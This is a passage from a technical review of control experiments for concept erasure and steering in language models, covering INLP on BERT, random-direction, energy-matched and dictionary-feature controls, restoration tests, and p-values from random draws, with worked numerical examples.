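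Erasing phrase boundaries slightly improved BERT's accuracy, although a probe could read them from the hidden states with 85 and 83 per cent accuracy. Collateral damage can't easily explain this improvement, because it would normally lower accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure (a rank correlation of about 0.09), though six points are too few to estimate the strength of the relationship reliably.

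### Why random deletion is mild at first and then ruinous

Deleting a third of the directions at random barely hurt BERT, but deleting three quarters cost 37.7 points. BERT predicts whichever word has the highest score. On average, random deletion multiplies every score by the same factor, 1 − k/d, which leaves their order unchanged. Any particular draw also pushes individual scores up or down, however, and these disturbances can change which word comes first. If we treat all directions as alike, their typical size relative to the surviving scores is proportional to

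√(k / (d − k))

The relative disturbance is 0.7 for coarse part of speech (264 directions deleted), 1.8 for fine part of speech (585), and 5.0 for dependency labels (738). It is therefore about seven times as large for dependency labels as for coarse part of speech, although the control deletes fewer than three times as many directions.

The direction counts may be too high, because they add up the classifiers' weight vectors over all rounds, and some of these vectors can be linear combinations of others. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the work in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, one INLP run with 738 counted directions lowered the rank of the hidden states by only 425. Random vectors are almost never linear combinations of one another until they span the whole space, so a control with the same count can delete more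 than INLP did. In that reproduction, random deletion did more harm than INLP for two of the three properties.

### When both edits delete everything

BERT is trained to predict hidden words, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word masked. BERT then had to infer the word from its context, and with no information erased, its accuracy fell to 56.98 per cent on one dataset and 57.71 per cent on the other.

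For coarse part of speech, INLP deleted 240 directions and lowered accuracy to 33.28 per cent, compared with 54.55 for random deletion. For named entities, accuracy was 48.39 per cent with INLP and 56.88 with random deletion. Phrase boundaries now seemed to matter very slightly, since erasing them left BERT's accuracy 0.6 and 1.1 points below the random control.

For dependency labels, INLP ran for 20 rounds of 41 vectors each, or 820 in total, although BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 4.67 per cent after both INLP and random deletion, and the divergence was 7.77 in both cases. The 820 random vectors span the whole space, so the control set every hidden state to zero, and INLP evidently did the same. BERT then had to give the same answer for every sentence, and that answer was right 4.67 per cent of the time. The comparison can't show whether BERT uses dependency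 labels, because two edits that delete everything will have the same effect either way.

Elazar and colleagues also plotted accuracy after each round of INLP alongside accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions. They report a consistent gap, with accuracy falling much more steeply under INLP. For properties that take hundreds of directions to erase, these curves are more informative than the endpoint because the early rounds leave most of the space intact. But a linear classifier can still detect the property after only a few rounds, so the early part of the curve shows the effect of removing only some of the information.

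### Which words BERT got wrong

An average over all words can hide whether erasing part of speech causes the errors one would expect from losing it. Elazar and colleagues therefore broke down the effect of erasing coarse part of speech by the type of the masked word to be predicted. The table shows five of the twelve types.

| Word to be predicted | Unedited | Random deletion | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
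| Conjunction | 78.01% | 72.94% | 4.28% |
| Particle | 96.40% | 95.71% | 18.74% |
| Determiner | 82.29% | 83.53% | 16.64% |
| Verb | 46.72% | 44.85% | 34.99% |
| Noun | 42.91% | 38.94% | 34.26% |

The largest losses were among conjunctions, particles and determiners, which are small closed classes. Knowing that the missing word is a determiner leaves few candidates, compared with thousands for a noun, so this is roughly where losing part of speech ought to hurt most. The errors are consistent with this. Where the correct words were "and", "of" and "a", the edited model predicted "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after it.

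This pattern is better evidence of a target effect than the average drop, since there is no obvious reason why general disturbance would turn conjunctions into verbs. It doesn't establish a target effect for every type of word. Nouns lost 8.7 points under INLP and 4.0 under random deletion, so an edit unrelated to part of speech would account for nearly half of the loss.

### Erasing at earlier layers

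In another experiment, Elazar and colleagues erased a property from one inner layer at a time and let the remaining layers run as usual. For each layer, they plotted how much lower accuracy was after INLP than after random deletion. For coarse part of speech, this gap was largest at layer 11 of 12 (40.99 points) when the word was visible, and around layer 3 and at layer 12 when it was masked.

Later layers often rebuilt an erased property, so a small loss from erasure at an inner layer doesn't show that BERT made no use of it. With the word visible, erasing coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers left probes on later layers within 5.7 to 12.7 points of their usual accuracy. With the word masked, the effect of erasure at layer 2 lasted much longer, and probes on the later layers reached only 32.7 to 42.1 per cent accuracy.

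### Giving the labels back

The random control accounts for the damage that any edit of a given rank would do, but not for the loss of correlated properties that INLP deletes along with the intended one. To check for that loss, Elazar and colleagues devised the restoration test, which they call the selectivity control. After the erasure, they append 32 numbers to each hidden state, with a different set for each label. They initialize these numbers randomly and train them together with the output layer, keeping the rest of BERT frozen. If accuracy returns to its original level, they conclude that losing the intended property is enough to explain the damage. If it doesn't, the erasure must have removed something else too.

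| Erased property | Visible: after INLP | Visible: labels restored | Masked: after INLP | Masked: labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 7.05% | 73.78% | 4.67% | 20.46% |
| Fine part of speech | 12.31% | 92.68% | 6.01% | 59.51% |
| Coarse part of speech | 61.92% | 97.26% | 33.28% | 66.49% |
| Named entity | 83.14% | 96.06% | 48.39% | 60.35% |
| Phrase start | 94.21% | 96.96% | 56.89% | 60.97% |
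| Phrase end | 94.32% | 96.93% | 56.19% | 60.80% |

Dependency labels fail the test in both settings, which Elazar and colleagues partly attribute to the number of directions deleted. For most of the other properties, accuracy ends up higher than the unedited model's, which was about 94 per cent with the word visible and 57 per cent with it masked.

If accuracy ends up higher than the original, the gain can't come only from restoring what the erasure removed. Elazar and colleagues report in a footnote that adding the labels and retraining also improves the unedited model, by 3 to 4 points. With the word visible, the recovered accuracy should therefore be compared with about 97 or 98 per cent instead of 94. Coarse part of speech still reaches that level. Fine part of speech, at 92.68 per cent, is about 5 points short of it, rather than 1.4.

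Retraining can also hide damage, because the output layer may learn to compensate for a disturbance that would have caused errors in the original layer. Similarly, the retrained classifiers of Kumar and colleagues lost less accuracy than the frozen ones. Results can also depend on how the retraining is done. For masked coarse part of speech, restored accuracy is 59.79 per cent in the 2020 version of the paper and 66.49 per cent in the 2021 version, although accuracy after INLP is 33.28 per cent in both.

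The true labels can contain more information than the erasure removed. When the word is masked, BERT has to infer its part of speech from the context. A probe reads the coarse tag from the hidden state with 84.4 per cent accuracy, whereas the restored label is always correct. In the masked dependency experiment, the edited hidden states contained no information, so the label was the retrained layer's only source of information. It still raised word prediction accuracy from 4.67 to 20.46 per cent.

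The test is also worst at detecting damage to properties that correlate with the erased one, which is the damage it was meant to find. Suppose INLP has deleted a word's position along with its grammatical function. Because the two correlate, restoring the function label also gives the model some information about position, and the label repairs more of the collateral damage when the correlation is stronger. Elazar and colleagues accept that the erasure may have removed unrelated properties even when accuracy recovers, since the model may use the labels to compensate. A failed restoration is therefore more informative than a successful one, because it indicates damage that neither the labels nor retraining could repair.

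### Hewitt and Liang's control tasks

Elazar and colleagues considered whether an existing control from probing research would work for erasure. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to test whether a probe with high accuracy had found part of speech in the hidden states or had only learned which tag goes with which word. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always have tag 17. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, so it can't do better than chance on words missing from its training data.

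On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones, so its selectivity, in their sense of the word, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was 4.5. The second probe's accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence of how ELMo represents part of speech, because the probe could have done almost as well by memorising.

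To apply this control to erasure, one would run INLP on the random tags and compare the damage with that from erasing the real tags. Elazar and colleagues argue that this comparison is not neutral. The random tags depend only on word identity, so erasing them removes the model's ability to tell words apart. The model needs that ability to predict words, and word identity also correlates strongly with part of speech. A large drop after erasing random tags would therefore not help much in judging whether the drop after erasing real tags was genuine.

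They ran the comparison anyway, with the word masked. Accuracy fell more slowly over the rounds than when they erased the real properties, but faster than when they deleted random directions. They attribute the second difference to the loss of word identity.

Their objection to using random tags as a baseline is sound, but the result also affects how to interpret the random-direction control. Removing directions that a classifier learned from meaningless tags did more damage than removing random directions. So when erasing a real property does more damage than removing random directions, the gap may come partly from deleting information about which word it is, and only partly from deleting grammatical information.

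### Entangled properties and unequal ranks

Elazar and colleagues warn against reading their results as straightforwardly causal. They write that it isn't clear whether neural networks represent a property such as part of speech separately from other properties of the text. Even if networks do, nobody knows how to find that representation reliably. They therefore treat the information they delete as an approximation of the property they want to study.

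They also decline to rank the properties by importance, because the edits deleted different numbers of directions. Erasing coarse part of speech deleted 264 directions and lowered accuracy by 32.2 points, while erasing named entities deleted 133 and lowered it by 10.9. The number of directions depends partly on the number of labels, since each round deletes one direction per label when there are more than two. For the same reason, they advise against comparing results for visible words with results for masked ones.

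In one experiment, they fixed the number of rounds at 60. Each time, they erased only the distinction between one part of speech and all the others, with the words masked. Random deletion left accuracy between 56.05 and 56.49 per cent, compared with 56.98 for the unedited model. Erasing the distinction between determiners and other words lowered it to 51.04 per cent. The figure was 55.79 for nouns and 55.95 for adjectives, both less than 0.3 points below the lowest random result.

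## What a random control has to match

The random control for BERT deleted as many directions as INLP did, but it may have removed less of the hidden states' energy. Erasing the concept may therefore do more harm than the control simply because it changes the hidden states more.

Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, measured how large the difference in energy can be. The data were 636 short sentences scored by hand from −5 (despair or self-blame) to +5 (peace and compassion). In each of five transformer representations, Zhao trained a linear probe to predict the score and used its weight vector as the concept direction. This direction accounted for between 1.63 and 4.82 per cent of the variance. Random directions averaged between 0.049 and 0.259 per cent, and in every representation the concept direction accounted for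 more variance than any of the 500 random directions.

The five representations have between 384 and 2,048 dimensions, so the random figures agree with the 1/d rule. The concept direction carried almost a hundred times as much variance as a typical random direction in the largest representation, and about six times as much in the smallest. Deleting one random direction therefore removes much less variance than the erasure it is supposed to match.

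This gap makes one of the clearest results from a matched-rank control hard to interpret. Nadaf fine-tuned a language model on narrowly bad advice, after which 27.7 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful. Projecting the persona subspace out of the hidden states throughout training reduced this to 0.0 per cent, whereas projecting out a random subspace of equal rank left it at 27.5 per cent. Nadaf points out that the control matched the rank, the layers and the operation, but not the share of the hidden states' squared length that lies in the subspace. Four random directions out of 5,120 carry about 0.08 per cent of it. The persona subspace may be what makes bad advice spread to other topics, or removing a larger share of the hidden states during training may have had a broader effect. Nadaf did rule out one alternative, that the result depended on the subspace's overlap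 with a direction for assistant-like behaviour. The rate was still 0.0 per cent after Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the experiment.

### Very few directions, or nearly all of them

Matched-rank controls are least informative when the erasure deletes very few directions or nearly all of them. Deleting two random directions out of a thousand rarely does harm, so if erasing the concept does any harm, it will look worse than the control, whatever the cause. If it does no harm, the control can't show whether the model doesn't use the concept or the erasure failed to remove it.

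*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem on a task where the features that determine the answer are known. The model reads two sentences that differ in one noun phrase and decides whether the second follows from the first. "I saw an animal" follows from "I saw a dog", but "I did not see an animal" does not follow from "I did not see a dog". The answer depends on whether the new phrase is more general, more specific or unrelated, and on the context's monotonicity, meaning whether it preserves the direction of inference or reverses it, as "not" does. A model that solves the task by this logic needs both features, so erasing them should ruin its accuracy.

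Rozanova and colleagues ran INLP on five BERT and RoBERTa models, editing the hidden state that enters the classification head. The table shows the two models that did the task best, both versions of RoBERTa. The arrows give accuracy before and after erasure. In the last row, the erased concept is the correct answer itself.

| Erased label | Model 1: probe | Model 1: task | Model 2: probe | Model 2: task |
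|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between phrases | 80.6 → 40.2 | 79.8 → 79.9 | 62.7 → 26.2 | 80.0 → 80.2 |
| Monotonicity | 87.7 → 41.4 | 79.8 → 79.7 | 89.8 → 46.5 | 80.2 → 80.2 |
| Both features combined | 64.5 → 20.5 | 79.8 → 80.1 | 57.6 → 8.1 | 80.1 → 78.4 |
| Correct answer | 78.1 → 40.6 | 79.8 → 78.2 | 82.8 → 57.9 | 80.2 → 63.7 |

A model may still use a feature even if erasing it doesn't lower the model's accuracy. Otherwise, Model 1 would be using neither feature, and hardly even its own answer. When INLP erased the answer, the probe lost accuracy in three of the five models. Of these, only Model 2 became much worse at the task, by 16.5 points. A third model, which was much less accurate to begin with, gained 0.1 points. In the remaining two models, task accuracy stayed exactly the same, but the probe's accuracy also changed by no more than half a point, so those runs don't test whether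 the model uses the answer.

The erasure must have left some information about the answers in Model 1, because the model couldn't answer correctly without it. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP deleted too few directions from a highly redundant representation. They also describe the model's final layer as linear. If only a linear layer followed the edit, it achieved 78 per cent accuracy on states where the probe reached only about 41 per cent, so the probe must have missed information that a linear classifier can use. The standard BERT and RoBERTa classifiers also have a small nonlinear layer before the final one, which might recover information that no linear probe can detect. In either case, the second premise of the amnesic argument fails. The random control couldn't reveal this, because deleting a few random directions had no effect either.

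They then reversed the edit, keeping only the directions the probes had found and deleting the rest, a method they call mnestic probing. Task accuracy rose steeply as they added directions for the correct answer or for both features combined, and almost as steeply with directions for the relation between phrases. It rose only slightly faster with directions for monotonicity than with random ones. This comparison is more informative because keeping only a few random directions usually does affect the model.

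At the other extreme, the erasure removes so much of the hidden state that the model may fail whichever directions are gone, as BERT did when both edits deleted everything. But in the mnestic experiments, keeping three random directions sometimes gave full accuracy and sometimes far lower accuracy. When so few remain, the result depends heavily on which ones the researcher draws. Three may sometimes have been enough because choosing among a few answers takes much less information than choosing a word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

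### Matching the energy

An energy-matched control deletes random directions that carry about as much energy as the concept directions. The right measure of energy is mean squared length if the erasure sets coordinates to zero, and variance if it sets them to their mean.

One way to match the energy is to delete more random directions. In Zhao's largest representation, matching one concept direction would take about 99 random ones. The control would then have a much higher rank than the erasure, and its loss would be spread over many directions instead of concentrated in one.

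The alternative is to keep the rank the same and choose directions with more variance. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions e₁, e₂ and so on, along which the hidden states vary independently in the linear sense, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. A mixture of two of them, cos θ · e₁ + sin θ · e₂, has variance

λ₁ cos²θ + λ₂ sin²θ

To reach a target variance v between λ₂ and λ₁, the researcher sets

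cos²θ = (v − λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

If the variance is 10 along e₁ and 2 along e₂, and the target is 4, then cos²θ is 0.25 and the control direction is 0.5e₁ + 0.87e₂. By mixing more components, the researcher can draw at random from many directions with the same variance. Each control direction should be perpendicular to the concept direction, because otherwise the control also deletes part of the concept.

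If erasing the concept direction still does more harm than erasing these controls, the amount of energy it carries can't be the reason. But later layers may be unusually sensitive to that direction for reasons unrelated to the concept, since the experiments with world models showed that energy doesn't determine sensitivity. Matching mean squared length can also produce a control that contains one of the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found, and zeroing that activation might ruin the model regardless of what the concept does.

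### Matching the size of the edit

Another control moves every hidden state exactly as far as the erasure did, but in a random direction. An orthogonal projection moves h by a distance of |w·h|, so the control replaces h with

h − |w·h| r

where r is a random vector of length one. This tests whether any change of that size would have done the same harm.

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of control to examine a method for stopping language models from revealing personal data. The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. Each direction is called a feature, and its activation is how much of it a given hidden state contains. Researchers look for a feature that seems to represent personal data and weaken it. They usually count this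 as a success if the model then assigns the private text a lower probability.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three language models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on synthetic clinical notes that ended with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They trained sparse autoencoders at three layers of each model. For each layer and type of data, they used a small set of patients to select the feature that, when weakened, most reduced the log-probability of the private text, and then tested it on 50 other patients. This gave 36 combinations of model, layer and data type.

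Their edit subtracted twice the feature's contribution to the hidden state. Subtracting it once would delete the contribution, but subtracting it twice reverses it, so the edit is steering rather than erasure. Steering and erasure pose the same problem when choosing a control. Their control made equally large changes at the same tokens but in a random direction, and they averaged the results over three draws.

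In 17 of the 36 combinations, the selected feature lowered the average log-probability by at least 0.3, which would normally count as success. In 8 of those 17, random directions lowered it more. For names at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the selected feature lowered it by 2.8, while random directions lowered it by 7.5 and had the larger effect for all 50 patients. Only one combination, names at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, met a stricter standard that required the feature to have at least five times the effect of random directions on two measures.

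A random direction may be an unfair comparison because hidden states normally vary so little along it. In Zhao's largest representation, the standard deviation along the concept direction is about ten times that along a typical random direction (the square root of 99). Moving a hidden state in a random direction by one standard deviation of the concept would therefore put it about ten standard deviations from its usual position, as measured along that random direction. The model might then fail because no such state occurred in training. Lee and colleagues raise this objection and ran another control to address it.

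### Using directions from a learned dictionary

For this second control, Lee and colleagues replaced the random vector with the direction of another feature from the same dictionary. They drew 20 features for each of four combinations, all involving names, and kept the size of the change and the tokens it affected the same. The hidden states do vary along these directions, so the objection about unfamiliar directions is weaker. The table shows the change in log-probability, where more negative values mean stronger suppression.

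| Model and layer | Selected feature | Random directions | Dictionary directions (mean ± s.d.) | Dictionary directions stronger than selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 ± 0.014 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 ± 0.30 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 ± 3.48 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 ± 6.38 | 20 of 20 |

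At layer 8 of Llama, the choice of control reversed the conclusion. The selected feature had more than twice the effect of random directions, but a weaker effect than most dictionary directions. At layer 20 of Gemma, the dictionary control confirmed the earlier result, so the unfamiliarity of random directions can't fully explain that result.

The edits with dictionary directions are still artificial. Lee and colleagues applied them wherever the selected feature was active, even if the replacement feature wasn't, so they often subtracted a feature that wasn't there. The results also depend on the edit's strength. At layer 18 of Qwen, the selected feature had a larger effect than random directions when they subtracted its contribution once or twice, but a smaller one when they subtracted it three times or more.

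They also ran an experiment closer to erasure, setting a feature to zero just before the private text. They measured how much more probable the text was when the model had already seen it than when it had seen a different value. They compared how much of this advantage remained after deleting the feature with how much remained after deleting a random direction of matched size. The ratio of the two was between 0.5 and 2 for 146 of 150 features, which they classed as indistinguishable from random.

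That range is too wide to rule out sizeable effects. In Llama, deleting a random direction reduced the advantage for email addresses only from 3.560 to 3.559. A feature whose deletion removed 40 per cent of the advantage would have a ratio of about 0.6 and would still count as indistinguishable. Since the random deletion removed almost none of the advantage, comparing how much each deletion removes would be better.

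### Matching how often features are active, and how strongly

Most dictionary features are inactive on most tokens, and deleting an inactive feature changes nothing. So if a researcher deletes features that are often active, a control made of rarely active ones will look harmless.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) matched their control features on both frequency and strength of activation. They pushed the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics while it answered questions. In 3.8 per cent of responses, the model broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. Setting 26 selected features to zero reduced this to 2.8 per cent. For the control, they drew three sets of 26 other features that were active about as often, and about as strongly when active. Setting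 these to zero instead gave a rate of 4.2 per cent, not significantly different from 3.8.

Matching on both how often and how strongly a feature is active is stricter than matching on energy (mean squared activation) alone. A feature that is active on 1 per cent of tokens with a strength of 10 has an energy of 0.01 × 10² = 1, the same as a feature that is always active with a strength of 1. Deleting the first makes a large change to a few hidden states, while deleting the second makes a small change to all of them.

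The control makes it less likely that deleting any 26 active features would have reduced self-correction. But McKenzie and colleagues matched the control features to the selected ones on ordinary responses, then deleted each set during steered responses. The selected features were 4.4 times as active while the model was off topic as in baseline responses. If the control features' activity did not increase as much, deleting them was a smaller edit during the off-topic text, where the comparison matters most.

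### Fitting directions to shuffled labels

A concept direction also differs from a random one because it comes from fitting a probe to hidden states, which may favour certain kinds of direction whatever the labels mean. To test for this, a researcher can shuffle the labels among the examples, fit a new probe in the same way and delete the resulting direction.

Zhao ran this control and measured how well a newly trained probe could predict the scores from the edited states. In one representation, the probe explained 79.1 per cent of the variance in the scores before any edit, 49.9 per cent after Zhao deleted the concept direction, and 78.9 per cent after Zhao instead deleted a direction fitted to shuffled scores. In the largest representation, the figures were 78.1, 27.3 and 77.6 per cent. The concept direction evidently contained much of the readable information about the scores. But because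 Zhao trained a new probe after each edit, the experiment doesn't show how either deletion would affect a frozen model.

Directions fitted to shuffled scores carried more variance than random directions, but much less than the concept direction. To see why they can carry more than random ones, suppose the hidden states vary along two perpendicular directions with variances of 9 and 1. A random direction in this plane carries a variance of 5 on average. The difference between the means of two large random groups of examples carries about 7 on average, because the means differ more along the direction with more variance. Other fitting methods may be biased toward different directions. Shuffling therefore accounts for the bias of the fitting method, but it doesn't match the variance of the concept direction.

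With INLP, the researcher also has to fix the number of rounds in advance. A probe trained on shuffled labels normally can't do better than guessing on new data, so INLP's usual stopping rule would end the procedure before it deleted anything. Labels shuffled over individual examples have no link to word identity, unlike Hewitt and Liang's random tags, so Elazar and colleagues' objection to those tags doesn't apply.

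Shuffling also breaks the link between the concept and every feature that correlates with it, so the control can't detect the problem that Kumar and colleagues describe. A probe for gender may also pick up profession, but a probe trained on fully shuffled gender labels will pick up neither. The researcher can instead shuffle the gender labels only among people with the same profession. The shuffled labels still correlate with profession but contain no other information about gender. If deleting this probe's direction does nearly as much harm as deleting the original one, much of the original harm may come from losing profession. This works only for correlated features that someone has labelled.

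### Using another concept's subspace

The most demanding of these controls is a subspace fitted in the same way to a different concept. It tests whether any meaningful subspace would have the same effect.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, a study of how language models infer a task from examples in the prompt. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with inconsistent examples, which lowered its accuracy. They then replaced part of the hidden state, rather than erasing it, with the corresponding part from a run with consistent examples. Replacing a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, recovered 78.8 per cent of the lost accuracy, while replacing all the other dimensions recovered none. Replacing random subspaces of equal rank, or subspaces fitted to other tasks, had little effect.

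One possible control for erasure is to delete the subspace for another concept, such as verb tense when testing whether the model uses grammatical number. If both deletions harm verb agreement equally, the experiment gives no reason to think that number has a special role. The result depends on the other concept, however. It is easy to show that deleting number does more harm if the other concept carries little energy, and very hard if the task also needs that concept.

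Lee and colleagues' selection procedure chose the same feature for names, IDs, phone numbers and email addresses at one layer in each of the three models. The effect of weakening this feature therefore can't be evidence of a mechanism specific to names.

### When the control deletes something the model needs

The more closely a control resembles the concept directions, the more likely it is to delete other features that the task needs, and so to overestimate collateral damage. Suppose that erasing a concept lowers accuracy by 20 points, of which 15 are the target effect and 5 are collateral damage. If the control deletes another useful feature and also lowers accuracy by 20 points, the concept will appear not to matter.

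A random control that matches the energy of the deleted directions can be hard to keep separate from them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) studies small transformers that learned arithmetic with numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, a task whose algorithm is well understood. Deleting the directions that the algorithm uses lowered accuracy by at least 96.1 percentage points in all 100 models. The models have 128 dimensions, but their representations of the answers vary along only about 8 to 10. If those dimensions hold most of the variance, a control with matching energy has to use many of the same ones. Deleting it would probably ruin the model too, even though the original directions clearly matter.

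The dictionary control may have a similar problem. Lee and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on 50,000 clinical notes that all ended with personal data, so some of the randomly chosen features may help to produce names. The results for Gemma therefore show that the drop in log-probability isn't evidence of a special role for the selected feature, but the feature may still have something to do with names. Lee and colleagues claim only that it was not unusually effective.

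Using several controls helps because deleting an equal number of random directions tends to underestimate collateral damage, while the most closely matched controls may overestimate it. The evidence that a concept matters is much stronger when erasing it does more harm than every control. If erasing it does more harm than only the weakest control, the result is ambiguous.

### How many random draws

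Many experiments, like the BERT control, rely on a single random draw. At layer 8 of Llama, 14 of the 20 dictionary directions had a stronger effect than the selected feature and 6 had a weaker one. A researcher who drew only one of them could have concluded by chance that the selected feature had either a weaker or a stronger effect than a random direction. Rozanova and colleagues warn of the same problem after seeing how much their random results varied.

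Testing one random subspace on more prompts does not show how much results vary between subspaces. Nadaf's random control used only one subspace. Its harm rate was 0.993 times that of the model without any projection, with a confidence interval from 0.924 to 1.070, but that interval reflects only the variation across prompts.

With n random draws, a researcher can calculate a p-value from ranks. Let b be the number of draws that do at least as much harm as erasing the concept. Then

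p = (1 + b) / (n + 1)

Zhao uses this formula to test whether probes predict real labels better than shuffled ones. If the concept direction were another draw from the same distribution, it would be equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(n + 1), which is therefore the smallest possible p-value. Adding 1 to the top and bottom counts the concept direction itself and prevents a p-value of zero.

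For the dictionary directions of Lee and colleagues, the formula gives p = 1/21, or 0.048, for layer 16 of Llama, 0.14 for layer 18 of Qwen, 0.71 for layer 8 of Llama and 1 for layer 20 of Gemma. The p-value can't be below 0.25 with the three control sets of McKenzie and colleagues, or below 0.5 with a single draw.

A researcher needs at least 19 random draws to reach a p-value of 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. Testing many concepts or layers takes more draws, because some will rank first by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 36 tests at a threshold of 0.05 each require a p-value of at most about 0.0014, which takes at least 719 draws per test.

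The p-value is also valid only if the researcher chose the concept direction and the controls in comparable ways. If the concept direction was the most harmful of 50 candidates, each control should also be the most harmful of 50 random directions, chosen on the same data. And if the concept direction has a hundred times as much energy as the controls, a low p-value may reflect only that difference, however many controls the researcher draws.

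## Measuring damage on tasks and properties that should not change

A random control is hard to match to a concept direction in rank, energy and size at once. A researcher can avoid this problem by keeping the experiment's edit and measuring something the concept shouldn't affect.

### What to measure

One option is to probe the edited hidden states for other properties. After erasing the subject's number, for example, a researcher can check whether a probe can still predict the verb's tense. If a probe trained on unedited states does worse, the edit has disturbed the tense information or moved the states to where that probe no longer works. Retraining the probe on the edited states shows what information is left, but not whether a frozen layer can still use it. Probes cover only the properties that someone has labelled, and they may detect damage to a property the model never uses.

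Another option is to measure how far the edit moves the model's output probabilities, as Elazar and colleagues did with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This needs no labels for other properties. If p(x) is the probability of word x before the edit and q(x) its probability afterwards, the divergence is

KL = sum over all words x of p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to the words that actually come next. Both measures cover everything the model predicts, including predictions that change because the concept is gone. To measure collateral damage, a researcher therefore has to compute them on text where the concept shouldn't matter.

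An edit can cause a large divergence without reducing accuracy, or reduce accuracy while causing only a small divergence. Suppose that in "the boy with the keys ___ the door" a model gives "opens" a probability of 0.5 and "unlocks" 0.3, and an edit swaps the two. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.10, but the model is as likely as before to choose a singular verb. If the model instead gives "opens" 0.51 and "open" 0.49, and the edit swaps those, the divergence is only 0.0008, but the model's most likely verb is now the incorrect plural.

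Perplexity can hide damage to a rare ability because it averages over all tokens. An edit that makes one token in every hundred ten times less likely, and leaves the rest unchanged, raises perplexity by 2.3 per cent, for example from 10 to 10.23. So does an edit that makes every token about 2.3 per cent less likely.

Control tasks measure abilities directly, but accuracy on them changes only when the model's answers change. If the right answer scores far above the alternatives, erasure can disturb the representations considerably without changing accuracy.

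### One deletion, counted in two ways

An experiment on Llama-3.3-70B shows how much this choice matters. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave the model 100 requests that conflicted mildly with commonly trained values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model asked for clarification instead of answering about four in ten of them. The concept direction was the difference between the mean hidden states for these requests and for the others. Jalal-Kamali computed it from half the requests, deleted it at all 80 layers while the model responded to the other half, and then swapped the halves. A separate run deleted a random direction for comparison.

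| Measure | No deletion | Random direction | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification requests, first test half | 21 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Clarification requests, second test half | 23 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Responses whose text changed, first test half | – | 42 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Responses whose text changed, second test half | – | 44 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Deleting the random direction changed the text almost as much as deleting the concept direction, but had almost no effect on clarification requests. The changed text supports Jalal-Kamali's conclusion that the random deletion preserved the behaviour and wasn't simply too weak to affect the output.

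Detecting collateral damage from the random deletion would require grading the quality of the answers, ideally on unrelated questions too. Counting changed responses makes a trivial disturbance look large. The model always picked the most probable next token, so reversing one close choice early in a response can change every word after it without making the answer worse. Counting clarification requests misses damage to the quality of answers, because a response that answers the request badly counts the same as one that answers it well.

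### Scores for completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues turned the probe-based approach into two scores. They pass each edited hidden state to validation probes, which they trained on unedited states and on different data from that used to train the editing probes. A validation probe assigns a probability to each value of a property, such as singular and plural. The scores compare these probabilities using the total variation distance δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

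The ideal result depends on the kind of edit. If the edit deletes a concept with k possible values, the probe should give each value a probability of 1/k. A counterfactual edit instead switches the concept to another value, such as from singular to plural, so the probe should give the new value a probability of 1. The formulas are

completeness of a switch = 1 − δ(after, ideal)

completeness of a deletion = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(after, ideal)

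selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before) / m

The factor k/(k − 1) is there because the distance from equal probabilities can't exceed 1 − 1/k. Selectivity uses the probe for a different property, one that the edit should leave alone, and m is the largest distance possible given that probe's original probabilities. Canby and colleagues average both scores over the test sentences and combine them into a reliability score, their harmonic mean:

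reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose that after a deletion the probe for the subject's number still gives 0.9 to singular and 0.1 to plural. The distance from equal probabilities is 0.4, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If a probe for another two-valued property moves from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.1 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875. Reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, is then 0.33, while their ordinary average is 0.54. Canby and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that an edit that does nothing, and is therefore perfectly selective, can't score well.

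### Six methods on one agreement task

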